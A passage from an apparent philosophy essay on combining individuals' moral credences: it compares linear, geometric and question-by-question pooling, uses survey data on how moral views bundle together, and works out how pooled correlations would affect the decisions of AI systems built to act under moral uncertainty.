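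The choice of premises can matter a great deal. Let S be the claim that A and B have the same answer. Both camps have credence 0.62 in S. B can just as well be defined in terms of A and S, since B is true exactly when A and S are both true or both false. Suppose a pooler treats A and S as the premises. Each camp sees a correlation between these two claims, with covariances of 0.064 and −0.126, which average −0.031. The pooled credence in "A and S" is therefore 0.55 × 0.62 − 0.031 = 0.31. But "A and S" is the same proposition as "A and B", which also has credence 0.31 in the linear pool. So treating S as basic instead of B brings back the whole correlation between A and B.

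Hardly anyone would ask about S before B, but real cases can be less obvious. One person may reject animal farming outright, while another rejects it by combining beliefs about what animals feel and when causing pain is justified. It seems best to let the members say which questions they answer directly and which of those they consider unrelated. The pooler would then need to decide only when members disagree about this.

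Question-by-question pooling also fails to preserve agreement about combinations of answers. Both camps have credence 0.62 in S, but the pool has 0.495. Dietrich and List consider a consensus on a non-basic proposition less compelling because it may be spurious, meaning that people agree on the proposition but not on its basis. The camps' agreement on S is of this kind, since they reach 0.62 for opposite reasons.

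Question-by-question pooling is harder to accept when people are certain. The two people in the veto example each rule out "A and B", one because A is false and the other because B is false, yet this method gives "A and B" a credence of 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.20. If a policy would be disastrous in exactly that case, everyone in the group would consider it safe, but the pooled credence would imply a roughly 20% chance of disaster.

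Pooling questions separately also allows different weights for each. A committee could give a specialist in animal ethics more weight on A and a criminologist more weight on B, whereas linear pooling over states must use the same weights for both. But different weights are safe only for questions that the members consider unrelated. Suppose two people are certain that A implies B, and one has credence 0.8 in both claims while the other has 0.2 in both. If the more confident person gets 80% of the weight on A but only 50% on B, the pooled credences are 0.68 in A and 0.50 in B, even though a claim can't be more probable than something it implies. Dietrich and List prove that, for premises like A and B, a rule must treat all the premises alike if it pools each one by itself and preserves every unanimous certainty that one premise implies another.

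Finally, the order of learning and pooling can matter. The order makes no difference if the group learns that A is true or learns that B is true, because no one changes their credence in the other claim. But if everyone learns only that at least one of the claims is true, averaging the camps' updated credences in A gives 0.77, whereas updating the pooled credences gives 0.73.

### Correcting only the independence that matters

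A pooler could also keep linear pooling and correct it where necessary. This fits Wagner's proposal (*Erkenntnis*, 2011) to protect only the significant independencies of one particular group. He explains it by comparing pooling with welfare economics. Kenneth Arrow looked for a rule for turning any set of individual preferences into a ranking for society. Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson took one set of preferences as given and asked how to rank the options for the people who held them.

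Wagner takes the second approach to pooling and describes several methods for it. A simple way to apply the idea, which need not be one of his, has three steps:

1. Calculate the linear pool.
2. List the independencies that every member accepts and would still accept if their credences in the single claims changed.
3. Replace the pooled credences for the listed combinations with the products of the pooled single credences, and leave the rest of the pool alone as far as possible.

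If A and B are the only questions and the list contains only "A and B are independent", this gives the same result as question-by-question pooling. The results differ once we add a third question, C. Suppose the camps disagree about C as before. In the linear pool, the credence in C is 0.82 if both practices are wrong and 0.10 otherwise, or 0.324 overall. The correction lowers the joint credence in A and B from 0.31 to 0.2475. If the conditional credences in C stay the same, the credence in C falls to 0.279, although nobody has become less confident of it. The pooler could instead keep C at 0.324, but would then have to change the conditional credences. Either choice preserves the connection between C and the other two claims, whereas multiplying all three credences would make C independent of them.

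Another option is to adjust people's weights until the between-person covariance is zero. Equal weights happened to achieve this in the earlier example with three people. With two opinions that differ on both questions, this works only if one of them gets all the weight. It is also hard to see why someone's opinion should count for less just because that makes the covariance zero.

The main disadvantage of correcting a single set of opinions is that the result doesn't apply to any other set. If one member changes her mind, the pooler has to repeat the calculation and perhaps revise the list. That is manageable for an ethics committee that meets four times a year. A system that updates its credences continuously would need a general procedure for choosing the corrections, and that procedure would itself be a pooling rule.

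### Keeping the credences separate

The rules so far all produce a single credence in each proposition. Elkin and Wheeler, like Kyburg and Pittarelli, prefer to represent disagreement by a set of credence functions, each of which is one person's complete assignment of credences. The simplest version keeps every group member's function in the set without averaging them.

For the two camps, the set contains two credence functions. One assigns 0.8 to A, 0.7 to B and 0.56 to their conjunction, and the other assigns 0.3, 0.2 and 0.06. A and B are independent in both functions, so if the group learns B, its credence in A is still 0.8 or 0.3. The set also preserves agreements about combinations, such as the 0.62 that both camps here assign to A and B being both true or both false, and the unanimous 0.82 of the more sharply divided camps. In Elkin and Pettigrew's comparison, using the set is the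 only strategy that meets every requirement on their list.

The difficulty with a set of credences is knowing how to act on it. Suppose a ban on raising animals for food is worth 1 if A is true and −1 if it is false, and doing nothing is worth 0. The ban has an expected value of 0.6 for camp 1 and −0.4 for camp 2. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss two decision rules for sets. Maximality rejects an option only if there is another option that everyone expects to be better, so it allows both the ban and doing nothing. Γ-maximin ("gamma-maximin") chooses the option whose lowest expected value across the camps is highest. Here that is doing nothing, because 0 is better than −0.4. Under the linear pool, the ban has an expected value of 0.1, so it is better than doing nothing.

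Γ-maximin's recommendation depends on how one values inaction, though the rule may look cautious. If doing nothing is worth −1 when farming is wrong and 1 when it isn't, the lowest expected value of doing nothing is −0.6, and Γ-maximin then recommends the ban.

A set also records which opinions people hold but not how many people hold each one. If 9,999 people have camp 1's credences and one person has camp 2's, the set is the same as for two equal camps. Elkin and Pettigrew point out that an expert with extreme views could widen the group's range to about 0.01 to 0.99, and there is no accepted way to give that expert less weight. In a large survey, almost every moral question will probably have someone nearly certain on each side, so the full set will rarely give any guidance.

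One might try to make the set more useful by adding every weighted average of the members' credence functions. The reasoning, which Elkin and Pettigrew trace to the philosopher Isaac Levi, is that when people disagree, no compromise is uniquely rational, so a group should treat all the averages as possible compromises and suspend judgment between them.

But filling in the set brings the correlation back. An average that gives camp 1 weight w has a between-person covariance of 0.25 × w(1 − w), which is zero only if w is 0 or 1, so A and B are correlated in every added function. The same happens with Kyburg and Pittarelli's coin, where averaging gives two heads in a row a probability of 0.13 instead of the 0.09 that independence requires.

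The ranges of the credences don't reveal the problem. Learning B changes the weights in each average, but the averages for A still range from 0.3 to 0.8. A group that wants to preserve independence therefore has to report the credence functions themselves, not just the lowest and highest credence in each claim.

The difference can also affect decisions. Kyburg and Pittarelli give an example with three actions. One person prefers the third action, whose expected utility is 4.375, to the second, with 3.5625. Another prefers the first, with 3.125, to the second, with 2.9375. Neither would choose the second action, but it has the highest expected utility under the average of their credences, so filling in the set with such averages makes it permissible. Kyburg and Pittarelli warn that this can lead to unnecessary indecision. A mediator might welcome the extra option, but would be relying on credences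 that correlate claims both people treat as independent.

### Which rule suits which purpose

The table compares the rules on the two-camp example. The fourth column refers to both camps' shared credence of 0.62 that A and B have the same answer. The fifth shows whether a group that pools before learning something always gets the same result as if it had pooled afterward.

| Rule | Joint credence in A and B | Keeps A and B independent? | Keeps the agreed 0.62? | Order irrelevant? | One credence to act on? |
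|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling | 0.31 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Geometric pooling | 0.2455 | Yes, but a third question can undo it | No | Yes | Yes, unless vetoes rule out every state |
| Question-by-question pooling | 0.2475 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Linear pool with chosen corrections | 0.2475 | Yes, if on the list | No | No | Yes |
| Set of members' credences | 0.56 or 0.06 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
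| Set filled in with averages | 0.06 to 0.56 | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Question-by-question pooling seems the best default for a body that has to act on moral questions its members consider unrelated. It is easy to explain, works with large groups, and preserves the average credence on each question. If members do see connections, the pooler should ask about them and pool those answers separately. A pooler who thinks that being right about one question is some evidence of being right about another can add back part of the between-person covariance. For the camps, a carryover of t = 0.2 would give a joint credence of 0.26.

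Linear pooling is better for describing what a population thinks, as long as nobody treats the correlations as evidence about ethics. It also suits a group with a shared utility function, since such a group may value Mongin's guarantee about unanimous preferences more than keeping two claims independent.

Geometric pooling makes the most sense for a small group that expects to keep learning together. The members should agree on a fixed list of questions before anyone sees the answers, and none of them should report a credence of 0 or 1 unless they are certain. Twenty yes-or-no questions require rescaling over more than a million states, though Pennock and Wellman give a much faster method for when most questions have few direct connections.

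Correcting selected independencies is worthwhile if a few questions are unrelated to each other but others depend on them, as C does on A and B. It takes more judgment than the other methods, so the pooler should publish the list of corrections with the result.

If every member's credences favour the same option, the group can choose it without pooling. Otherwise, the pooler can work out which option is best under the linear pool and which is best under the question-by-question pool, and needs to choose between the pools only if those options differ.

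## How strongly moral views are bundled, and why

Averaging can create a large correlation between two questions in a big pool only if views on them are bundled, meaning that people's positions on one tend to go with their positions on the other. Researchers have measured bundling for decades, mostly on political questions and sometimes on moral ones, and its strength depends heavily on which people and questions they choose.

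### The American public

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Philip Converse (1964) called bundling "constraint", meaning how well one of a person's opinions predicts the others. He compared candidates for the US Congress with a sample of the public. On domestic issues, the average coefficient between two opinions was 0.53 for the candidates and 0.23 for the public.

These are gamma coefficients, which run higher than ordinary correlations. Among pairs of people who differ on both questions, gamma is the share who differ in the same direction minus the share who differ in opposite directions. When people split evenly on each of two yes-or-no questions, a gamma of 0.23 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.12, and a gamma of 0.53 to about 0.29.

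To turn these figures into a pooled covariance, assume that every answer is a credence of 0 or 1, so that all of the covariance lies between people. It is about 0.03 for the public and 0.07 for the candidates. Learning that the answer to one question is yes would raise the pooled credence in the other from 0.50 to 0.56 in the public's pool, and to 0.64 in the candidates'. Recruiting people who know a lot about politics could therefore make the problem worse. (Converse's domestic questions concerned matters such as jobs, schools and housing, so his figures are only a rough guide to moral ones.)

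In *Partisans without Constraint*, Baldassarri and Gelman (2008) used the National Election Studies, a long-running series of American surveys, to track two correlations from 1972 to 2004. Issue partisanship, the correlation between people's opinions and their party, rose substantially, while issue alignment, the correlation between pairs of opinions, hardly rose. Issue partisanship can change without issue alignment because some voters switch parties and keep all their opinions. Only issue alignment matters for pooling, which combines people's opinions and not their party labels.

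Austin Kozlowski, who returned to the question with James Murphy in 2021, said in an interview for the Niskanen Center's *The American Public's Growing Ideological Sophistication* that Americans are quickly aligning their positions with their party and, increasingly, with one another. Abramowitz's *Peak Polarization?* goes further, finding that a single liberal–conservative dimension largely explains ordinary Americans' preferences on the many issue questions in the 2020 election study. Converse's figure for the public is therefore probably too low for a pool of Americans today, at least on questions that divide the parties.

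Polls on a single topic rarely report correlations with other topics, but many report how far apart the parties are, which is nearly as useful. In July 2026, Pew surveyed 3,554 US adults about capital punishment. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans favor the death penalty for those convicted of murder* (2026) reports wide partisan gaps over whether the death penalty is morally justified. That question is close to B (the death penalty is always wrong), because one answer option was that the death penalty is morally wrong even when someone commits a crime like murder (Pew Research Center, *Views of administration of capital punishment by age, education, and race*, 2026).

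Two party gaps are enough to calculate how much covariance party alone creates. The two-camp formula applies, with each party as a camp. If the parties are equally large, the covariance in people's answers is

(gap on the first question) × (gap on the second question) / 4.

With gaps of 40 percentage points on both questions, this gives a covariance of 0.04, or a correlation of 0.16 if the whole population splits evenly on each. Disagreement within each party can raise or lower the total, so this estimates only one component and can't replace a measured correlation.

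### Professional philosophers

A pooler might prefer people who think about ethics for a living. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report a survey from 2020 to which they invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries. The 1,785 who completed it answered 40 main questions and at least 10 of another 60. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives these figures for four moral questions:

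| Question | Accept or lean towards | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Eating animals and animal products, in ordinary circumstances | Both permissible 48.0%; only animal products permissible 26.5%; neither permissible 18.4% | 1,764 |
| Abortion, first trimester, no special circumstances | Permissible 81.7%; impermissible 13.1% | 1,122 |
| Capital punishment | Permissible 17.7%; impermissible 75.1% | 1,122 |
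| Human genetic engineering | Permissible 64.2%; impermissible 19.5% | 1,059 |

To calculate correlations, Bourget and Chalmers scored each answer from −2 for rejecting a view to 2 for accepting it, with 1 for leaning towards it. Their list of the strongest correlations contains only one pair from this table. Philosophers who think abortion is permissible also tend to think genetic engineering is permissible, with a correlation of 0.36 among 826 people.

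The resulting pooled covariance depends heavily on how confident the respondents were. The next table shows two calculations, both of which leave out everyone who chose neither answer. The first treats every respondent as certain of their answer. The second gives each person credence 0.8 in the answer they chose and 0.2 in the other, and assumes that everyone treats the questions as independent. Both assume that the correlation would still be 0.36 without the finer scale.

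| | Answers as certainties | Credences of 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | 0.052 | 0.019 |
| Pooled correlation | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Pooled credence that genetic engineering is permissible | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| The same, given that abortion is permissible | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| The same, given that abortion is impermissible | 0.39 | 0.59 |

An argument that settled the abortion question against the majority would halve the pooled credence in an unrelated claim about genetics in the first calculation, and lower it by 7 percentage points in the second. The survey's distinction between accepting a view and leaning towards it gives some indication of which calculation is more accurate, but anyone pooling the answers would still have to decide what credence "lean towards" represents.

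The list doesn't include the pair closest to A (raising animals for food is wrong) and B. But it stops at correlations of 0.35, so the correlation between accepting omnivorism and accepting capital punishment can't be much stronger than that in either direction, and it could be far weaker. This limits how much learning B can change the pooled credence in A. About 48% of philosophers who took a side reject eating meat, and 81% reject capital punishment. If the correlation were 0.35 and every philosopher were certain of their answers, learning B would raise the pooled credence in A from 0.48 to 0.57, and learning that B is false would lower it to 0.12. If they instead had credences of 0.8 in the views they accept and 0.2 in those they reject, the pooled credence in A would start at 0.49 and move to 0.53 or 0.41.

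On the whole, philosophers' views are only loosely bundled. Bourget and Chalmers looked for underlying dimensions behind the differences in 101 answers. The first accounted for 12.3% of the variance and the second for 8.8%. They found some strong correlations and a few small clusters of answers, but no large clusters of closely related views. They warn that such results depend heavily on which questions a survey includes. This makes it risky to compare the philosophers with Abramowitz's Americans, who answered questions about public policy instead of metaphysics.

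### What theism explains

The survey also offers a clue to why some moral answers go together. The correlation between theism and the view that abortion is permissible is −0.65, one of the strongest on the list, and the correlation between theism and the permissibility of genetic engineering is −0.38. If belief in God were the only thing linking the two moral answers, their correlation would be the product of these two figures, or about 0.25. That is roughly two thirds of the observed 0.36. Among philosophers with the same view about God, the correlation would be about 0.16. (The three correlations come from slightly different sets of respondents, so this is an approximation.)

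A common ground of this kind may or may not create a correlation in a person's own credences. A philosopher who is certain that God doesn't exist can treat the two moral questions as independent. But suppose another philosopher has credence 0.5 in theism. Her credences that abortion and genetic engineering are permissible are 0.3 and 0.4 conditional on theism being true, and 0.9 and 0.8 conditional on its being false. She has a covariance of 0.06 between the two moral claims before any pooling. Learning that abortion is impermissible should make her more confident of theism, and so less confident that genetic engineering is permissible. A pooler who removed this correlation would discard part of her view.

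Other background factors seem to matter much less. Women were somewhat less likely than men to accept omnivorism (a correlation of −0.16) and capital punishment (−0.15), so gender alone would create a correlation of only about 0.02 between the two answers.

Even the order of the questions can change how strongly answers go together. Bourget and Chalmers compared the trolley problem, in which one can turn a runaway trolley towards one person to save five, with a case in which one must push a man off a footbridge to save the five. Almost everyone who would push the man would also turn the trolley. Among those who wouldn't push him, 84% would turn the trolley if they saw the trolley case first, but only 67% if they saw the footbridge case first. The gap between pushers and non-pushers was therefore about 16 points with the trolley first and 31 with the footbridge first. Bourget and Chalmers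 tested nine other pairs of related questions and found no significant effects after correcting for the number of tests, so this pair may be unusual. Randomising the order would still be sensible in any survey meant for pooling.

### From clustering to error

Some philosophers see bundling as a sign of irrationality. Michael Huemer (2016), in *Why People Are Irrational about Politics*, points out that one can often predict someone's opinion on one political issue from their opinion on a logically unrelated one. He calls two beliefs logically unrelated if neither would be evidence for or against the other. He argues that such beliefs would not cluster if people judged each issue on its evidence. Since they do cluster, he concludes that people must often hold them for other reasons, such as a wish to fit in with their group.

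Joshi's *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* uses this bundling to challenge individual partisans. A partisan accepts her party's position on many issues that are "rationally orthogonal", meaning that a position on one doesn't commit her to any position on the others. If she is justified in following the party line every time, her side must be reliable on all of these issues. The other side takes the opposite position each time, so it must be anti-reliable, that is, wrong more often than chance. But it is hard to see what could make a large group of people anti-reliable about so many unrelated issues.

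Suppose the parties disagree on ten yes-or-no issues and the partisan's side is right about nine, which leaves the other side right about one. Someone who knew nothing about the issues and guessed at random would do that badly only about 1% of the time. Ignorance therefore can't explain the other side's record, and the partisan needs another explanation. Joshi suggests that belonging to a partisan cluster is evidence that irrelevant influences have shaped one's beliefs, or that one has seen only a biased part of the evidence.

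The argument works only for issues that are unrelated, and Joshi's test for this seems too easy to pass. Accepting that the death penalty is always wrong doesn't commit someone to any view about farming. But for the opponent of all deliberate killing, B makes A more likely, so it isn't surprising if she accepts both. Huemer's definition is based on evidence instead of commitment, which makes it closer to probabilistic independence. However, whether one claim is evidence for another depends on what else a person believes, so Ruth and the opponent of all killing could apply the same definition and classify A and B differently.

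If people adopt their views as a package, learning that one camp is right about capital punishment gives a pooler little evidence about its credibility on farm animals. The carryover from one question to the other, t in the earlier formula, should then be close to zero, and so should the spillover.

### Ann and Beth on abortion

In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga uses the connections between moral questions for nearly the opposite purpose. He defends the view that someone who disagrees with an epistemic peer should give the peer's opinion as much weight as her own. One objection is that this would leave us with almost no convictions on controversial subjects, since some intelligent person always disagrees with us.

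Elga replies with the example of Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about related questions, such as whether human beings have souls and whether rights are central to ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these. So even if Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she has reason to expect Beth to be wrong about it too. She therefore doesn't regard Beth as a peer on abortion and needn't give Beth's view equal weight.

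Elga's allied questions plainly bear on abortion, which makes a high carryover reasonable. Joshi's argument concerns issues that don't bear on each other, so it is compatible with Elga's. A mistake about souls may well make Beth less credible about abortion, but if Ann also discounts Beth's view of abortion because of Beth's view of tax, Ann has the problem Joshi describes.

A pooler can make little use of Elga's reply in any case. Ann judges Beth by her own opinions about souls and rights, and Beth can judge Ann in the same way. Someone who wants to combine their views fairly should not adopt either standpoint in advance. The linear pool shifts weight between Ann and Beth only when someone settles one of the questions, and it shifts just as much whether that question is closely related to abortion or unrelated to it.

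### Competence and shared values

There are two natural replies to the charge that clusters of moral views are a sign of error. The first is that some people are better at moral reasoning than others. They tend to be right about many unrelated questions, so their answers correlate even though they judge each question on its merits.

Differences in people's reliability would create a correlation between their answers, but with a different pattern from the one Joshi describes. Suppose half of a population has a 90% chance of being right about each of five unrelated questions, while the other half guesses. Then the correlation between any two answers is 0.19. Two equally large, opposed camps produce the same correlation if each member has a 72% chance of taking their camp's position on each question.

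| | Good judges and guessers | Two opposed camps |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between any two answers | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Share of people with the most common set of five answers | 31% | 10% |
| Share of people with exactly the opposite set | 2% | 10% |

If some people are more competent at moral judgment, their answers should cluster around the right ones, while everyone else's are scattered. Competence can't explain a second cluster around the wrong answers, so if a survey finds two opposed clusters of similar size, competence explains at most a small part of the correlation. A single pairwise correlation doesn't distinguish one cluster from two, so a pooler who wants to appeal to competence should look at complete sets of answers. If many people give one set of answers and few give the opposite set, the result is harder to interpret, because it could reflect either competence or a small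 opposing camp.

The second reply is that the two sides hold different values, and each value bears on many issues. This can explain why views form two clusters without implying that anyone is anti-reliable by accident. A side that is wrong about one value could be wrong about all of these issues as a result.

*Animals Are People Too* (Park and Valentino, 2019) found that people who favour wider rights and more help for disadvantaged groups of humans are also more likely to support rights for animals. It used the long-running American General Social Survey and differences between state laws on the treatment of animals. Arizona, for example, bans the small metal crates that intensive farms use for breeding sows, while Kansas permits them. A general concern for those who are easily harmed would explain the finding well. But liberals in the United States might also hold both views because other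 liberals do, and we can't distinguish these explanations using a correlation in a survey.

If shared values are the explanation, many people should be able to say how the views are connected. Supposing B should raise their credence in A, and the within-person part of the covariance should be large. A pooler can check this by asking the third question, about how the claims are related, and Huemer's and Joshi's arguments give more reason to ask it. If people answer that A and B are unrelated, shared values don't explain their views on that pair, unless a value influences them without their noticing.

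### Party cues

Converse thought that politicians and writers create most bundles, and that the public learns which opinions go together, often without learning why. Researchers can test part of this by randomly varying which party people believe is behind a policy.

In *Party over Policy* (2003), Geoffrey Cohen described either a generous or a strict welfare programme to students. When he didn't mention a party, liberal students preferred the generous version and conservative students the strict one. When he told them which party supported the programme, they largely followed their own party, even if that meant liberals endorsing the strict version or conservatives the generous one. Most denied that the party's position had influenced them.

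Cohen assigned the labels at random, so the labels must have caused the difference. Donald Trump had at various times supported both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope used this to tell some respondents that he favoured the liberal position and others that he favoured the conservative one. Many Republicans moved towards whichever position they were told he held, especially those who knew little about politics. So a leader can change which answers go together, as well as strengthen an existing bundle.

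These experiments show that a cue can move opinions, usually on policies people haven't thought much about and for as long as the survey lasts, but they don't show how much of the bundling in a real population comes from cues. Someone who has firm views on abortion and has known for years what both parties say about it probably won't change those views because of one sentence in a questionnaire.

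The influence can also run the other way, from moral opinions to party and religion. In *Moral Power*, Paul Goren and Christopher Chapp (2017) used surveys that interviewed the same people several times and found that opinions on abortion and gay rights predicted later changes in party and religious commitments. Repeated interviews show which change came first, but they are weaker evidence of causation than an experiment, since something else, such as moving to a new town, could affect moral opinions quickly and party loyalty more slowly.

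Following a party can be rational. A voter who shares her party's values and has no time to study farm regulation may do well to trust the party on it, just as she trusts a doctor. Her mistake, if she makes one, is trusting fellow partisans more than their record justifies. Either way, the correlation in a pool of such voters mostly reflects the party's programme, so it is poor evidence about how the moral questions are related, and a larger sample won't make it better evidence.

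### Whether the same views go together elsewhere

If logic or human nature determined which views belong together, the bundles should look much the same in every country. Ariel Malka, Yphtach Lelkes and Christopher Soto (2019) tested this in *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?*, using survey data from 99 countries. Americans who are conservative on cultural questions such as abortion and homosexuality tend to be conservative on economics too. Malka and his colleagues found that the opposite correlation is more common across countries, with people who are traditional about culture tending to want more economic protection from the state.

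The comparison is strong evidence against any explanation that requires cultural and economic conservatism to go together. It doesn't rule out shared values as an explanation, since a wish for security could lead someone to favour both tradition and a generous welfare state. But the same wish would then have to lead to different economic views in different countries, and something else, such as the history of their parties, would have to explain why. The comparison also depends on people in 99 countries understanding the questions in roughly the same way.

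The sign can also change within one country. Greg Adams (1997), in *Abortion: Evidence of an Issue Evolution*, traced how American views on abortion came to follow party lines. In the early 1970s Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to support legal abortion, but by the 1990s they were clearly less likely. This changes the sign of one of the two gaps in the party-gap formula. The correlation that party creates between abortion and any issue that already divided the parties therefore changed sign too, even though any arguments connecting the two issues had not reversed.

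### How the population can change the sign

One could expect a pool to correlate the claims "abortion is wrong" and "the death penalty is wrong" either positively or negatively. The correlation could be positive because both claims could follow from the sanctity of human life, or negative because in the United States opposing abortion is a conservative position and opposing the death penalty is a liberal one.

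The correlation between views on abortion and the death penalty can change sign from one religious group to another. According to Discover's *1980-2000, the age of death and feticide*, American Catholics who opposed abortion were slightly more likely than other Catholics to oppose the death penalty. Among Protestants the two views seemed to be independent. Among Jews and people with no religion, opponents of abortion were more likely to support the death penalty. The data are old and the analysis is a simple comparison of percentages in a blog column, so the sizes of these differences deserve little trust. The change of sign is plausible, though, because Catholic teaching is one of the few prominent doctrines in the United States that condemn both practices.

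The survey of philosophers weakly shows the second pattern. Specialists in the philosophy of religion are less likely than other philosophers to think abortion permissible (correlation −0.42) and more likely to think capital punishment permissible (0.18). These differences alone would produce a correlation of about −0.08 between "abortion is wrong" and "capital punishment is wrong". American philosophers differ from the rest in the same directions (−0.13 and 0.18).

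The sign of a pooled correlation can therefore depend on whom the pooler recruits. Suppose the covariance between the two claims is 0.02 among Catholics and −0.04 among people with no religion, and that the two groups have the same average credence in at least one of the claims. The pooled covariance is positive if Catholics have more than two thirds of the weight and negative if they have less. At two thirds, the claims are independent in the pool, although they are not independent in either group.

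The groups usually differ on both averages, which adds a term to the covariance. If Catholics and the non-religious have equal weight, and Catholics are 30 percentage points more confident that abortion is wrong and 10 points more confident that the death penalty is wrong, the difference between the groups adds 0.0075. The total covariance is then −0.01 + 0.0075, or −0.0025. Slightly larger differences between the groups would make it positive, even with no change inside either group.

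Weighting a sample affects the covariance between moral views just as recruitment does. This happens when a pooler gives philosophers extra weight for their expertise, or adjusts a sample to match the national population by age but not by religion. It helps to calculate the covariance separately for the main religious, political and national groups before combining them. If the sign differs between groups, the pooled figure depends mainly on the mix of people, and a decision-maker in another country, or in the same country twenty years later, would have had a different mix.

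## What the correlation would change in an AI's decisions

An AI system that acts on pooled moral credences would often make the same choice whether or not the pool correlates the questions. The correlation matters mainly when an act's value depends on a combination of answers, or when the system keeps updating its credences after pooling. The calculations below are original except where an author is named. They apply to systems with explicit credences. A language model has no explicit list of credences to inspect, so it has to be tested differently.

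### Machines that are unsure about ethics

*Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki, 2023) implements a framework that Bogosian proposed in 2017. The machine has a credence in each of several moral theories. Under each theory, it scores the available acts by their choiceworthiness, meaning the strength of the reasons for choosing them. If a theory only ranks the acts, an act's score is the number of acts ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The machine divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation, so that no theory dominates just because its numbers are bigger. It then chooses the act with the highest credence-weighted total.

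Bogosian suggested that the credences could come from the share of philosophers who endorse each theory. Takeshita and colleagues took these shares to be 32% for consequentialism, 31% for deontology and 37% for virtue ethics, and treated them as equal. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) applied similar ideas to agents that learn by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The agents' credences come from the designer or a survey of stakeholders, and stay fixed.

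None of these proposals involves asking anyone for a joint credence in A (raising animals for food is wrong) and B (the death penalty is always wrong). But if every theory gives a definite answer to both questions, the theories and their weights determine one. Suppose, for illustration, that consequentialism endorses only A, deontology only B, and virtue ethics both. If the theories are weighted by the philosophers' shares, the machine has credence 0.69 in A, 0.68 in B and 0.37 in both. If A and B were independent, its credence in both would be 0.47. Learning B would therefore lower its credence in A to 0.54.

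A machine that is unsure about both questions needs at least four theories to treat them as independent, so with three, some correlation is unavoidable. With two theories that disagree about both A and B, settling either question settles the other.

Other proposals group people instead of principles. *Computer Says I Don't Know* (2021) represents a society's moral diversity by a small number of classes with distinct preferences. Takeshita and colleagues suggest that a machine could also combine one model per culture. In both cases, the joint credences depend on which views happen to occur together in each class or culture.

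A designer can avoid this by assigning credences to smaller units than whole moral theories. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, allow a "theory" to be a single moral consideration, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die. A and B could then have separate credences, and the designer would have to decide explicitly how A and B are related.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) is one of two recent proposals that fit the two-question picture less well. It ranks theories by priority instead of giving them credences, so there are no credences to correlate. If one theory favours stealing insulin and another forbids it, the AI follows the higher-ranked theory. Choosing between theories of equal rank requires a further procedure.

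Szabo and Modgil let the credence in a theory vary from one act to another. In their example, a country is under blockade and a firefighting robot can save either a patient or a hospital's stock of insulin. The robot starts with credence 0.6 in utilitarianism. Because it can't reliably predict how long the blockade will last, one of their adjustment rules cuts that credence to 0.13 for the act of saving the insulin. A system like this has no single joint credence in A and B, because the pool's weights differ for each act.

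A drawback of varying the weights is that the robot can choose an act that both theories rank lower. In another version of the example, one theory scores saving the insulin at 1 and saving the patient at 0, and the other scores them at 4 and 3. The robot still saves the patient, with a total of 2.61 against 2.2 for the insulin, because it gives the higher-scoring theory more weight when it evaluates saving the patient. Szabo and Modgil consider this a variation on Simpson's paradox, a close relative of Yule's fallacy of mixed records, and not necessarily a fault.

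### When the correlation changes nothing

If a decision depends only on A, the correlation with B can't affect it, because linear pooling gives the same credence in A whether or not B is on the questionnaire. *Aggregating Learned Probabilistic Beliefs* (2013) lists this as one of linear pooling's attractive properties and suggests critics may have dismissed the method too hastily.

Kyburg and Pittarelli don't consider it an advantage. In their example, a man asks two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and also whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. The answers to the second question should lead him to ignore one of the professors, but a pool with fixed weights gives the same credence in New Jersey as if he had never asked the second question. Answers to moral questions rarely reveal anyone's judgment so clearly, but the example shows that whoever sets the weights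 should first look at all of a person's answers.

The correlation also makes no difference if the stakes on the two questions add up. Let f be the part of an act's value that depends on A, and g the part that depends on B. Its expected value is the average of f + g over the four states, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

expected value = (average of f) + (average of g)

= āf(true) + (1 − ā)f(false) + b̄g(true) + (1 − b̄)g(false).

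The joint credence doesn't appear, so the two pools give the same expected value.

But the proof assumes that the system adds up the values without rescaling them. Dividing them by standard deviations, as Takeshita and colleagues do, can make the correlation affect decisions again. Suppose a ban on farming is worth 1 if A is true and −1 if A is false, while abolishing executions is worth 3 if B is true and 0 if B is false. The system can do either, both or neither. It treats the four combinations of answers as four theories, and its credences come from the two camps whose pooled joint credence in A and B is 0.31.

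| State | Linear pool | Question-by-question pool | Value of the ban | Standard deviation of the four options | Value after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 0.31 | 0.2475 | 1 | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| Only A true | 0.24 | 0.3025 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Only B true | 0.14 | 0.2025 | −1 | 1.58 | −0.63 |
| Neither true | 0.31 | 0.2475 | −1 | 0.50 | −2.00 |

Without the division, the ban has an expected value of 0.10 under both pools. With the division, it is −0.03 under linear pooling and 0.14 under question-by-question pooling, so the choice of pool determines whether farming continues. The division reduces the ban's value in any state where executions matter a great deal, which makes the ban's value depend on B.

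Variance voting, one of Ecoffet and Lehman's methods, also rescales each theory by how much its values vary. In Nash voting, another of their methods, each theory has a limited budget of votes for a series of decisions, so a theory that uses many votes on executions has fewer left for farming. A designer who uses either method can't assume that additive stakes make the correlation harmless.

### When the stakes interact

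Let v(both), v(only A), v(only B) and v(neither) be the values of an act in the four states. The interaction term is

I = v(both) − v(only A) − v(only B) + v(neither).

It is zero if the stakes add up. Otherwise, since the joint credence is the only number on which the two pools differ,

expected value under linear pooling − expected value under question-by-question pooling = I × covariance.

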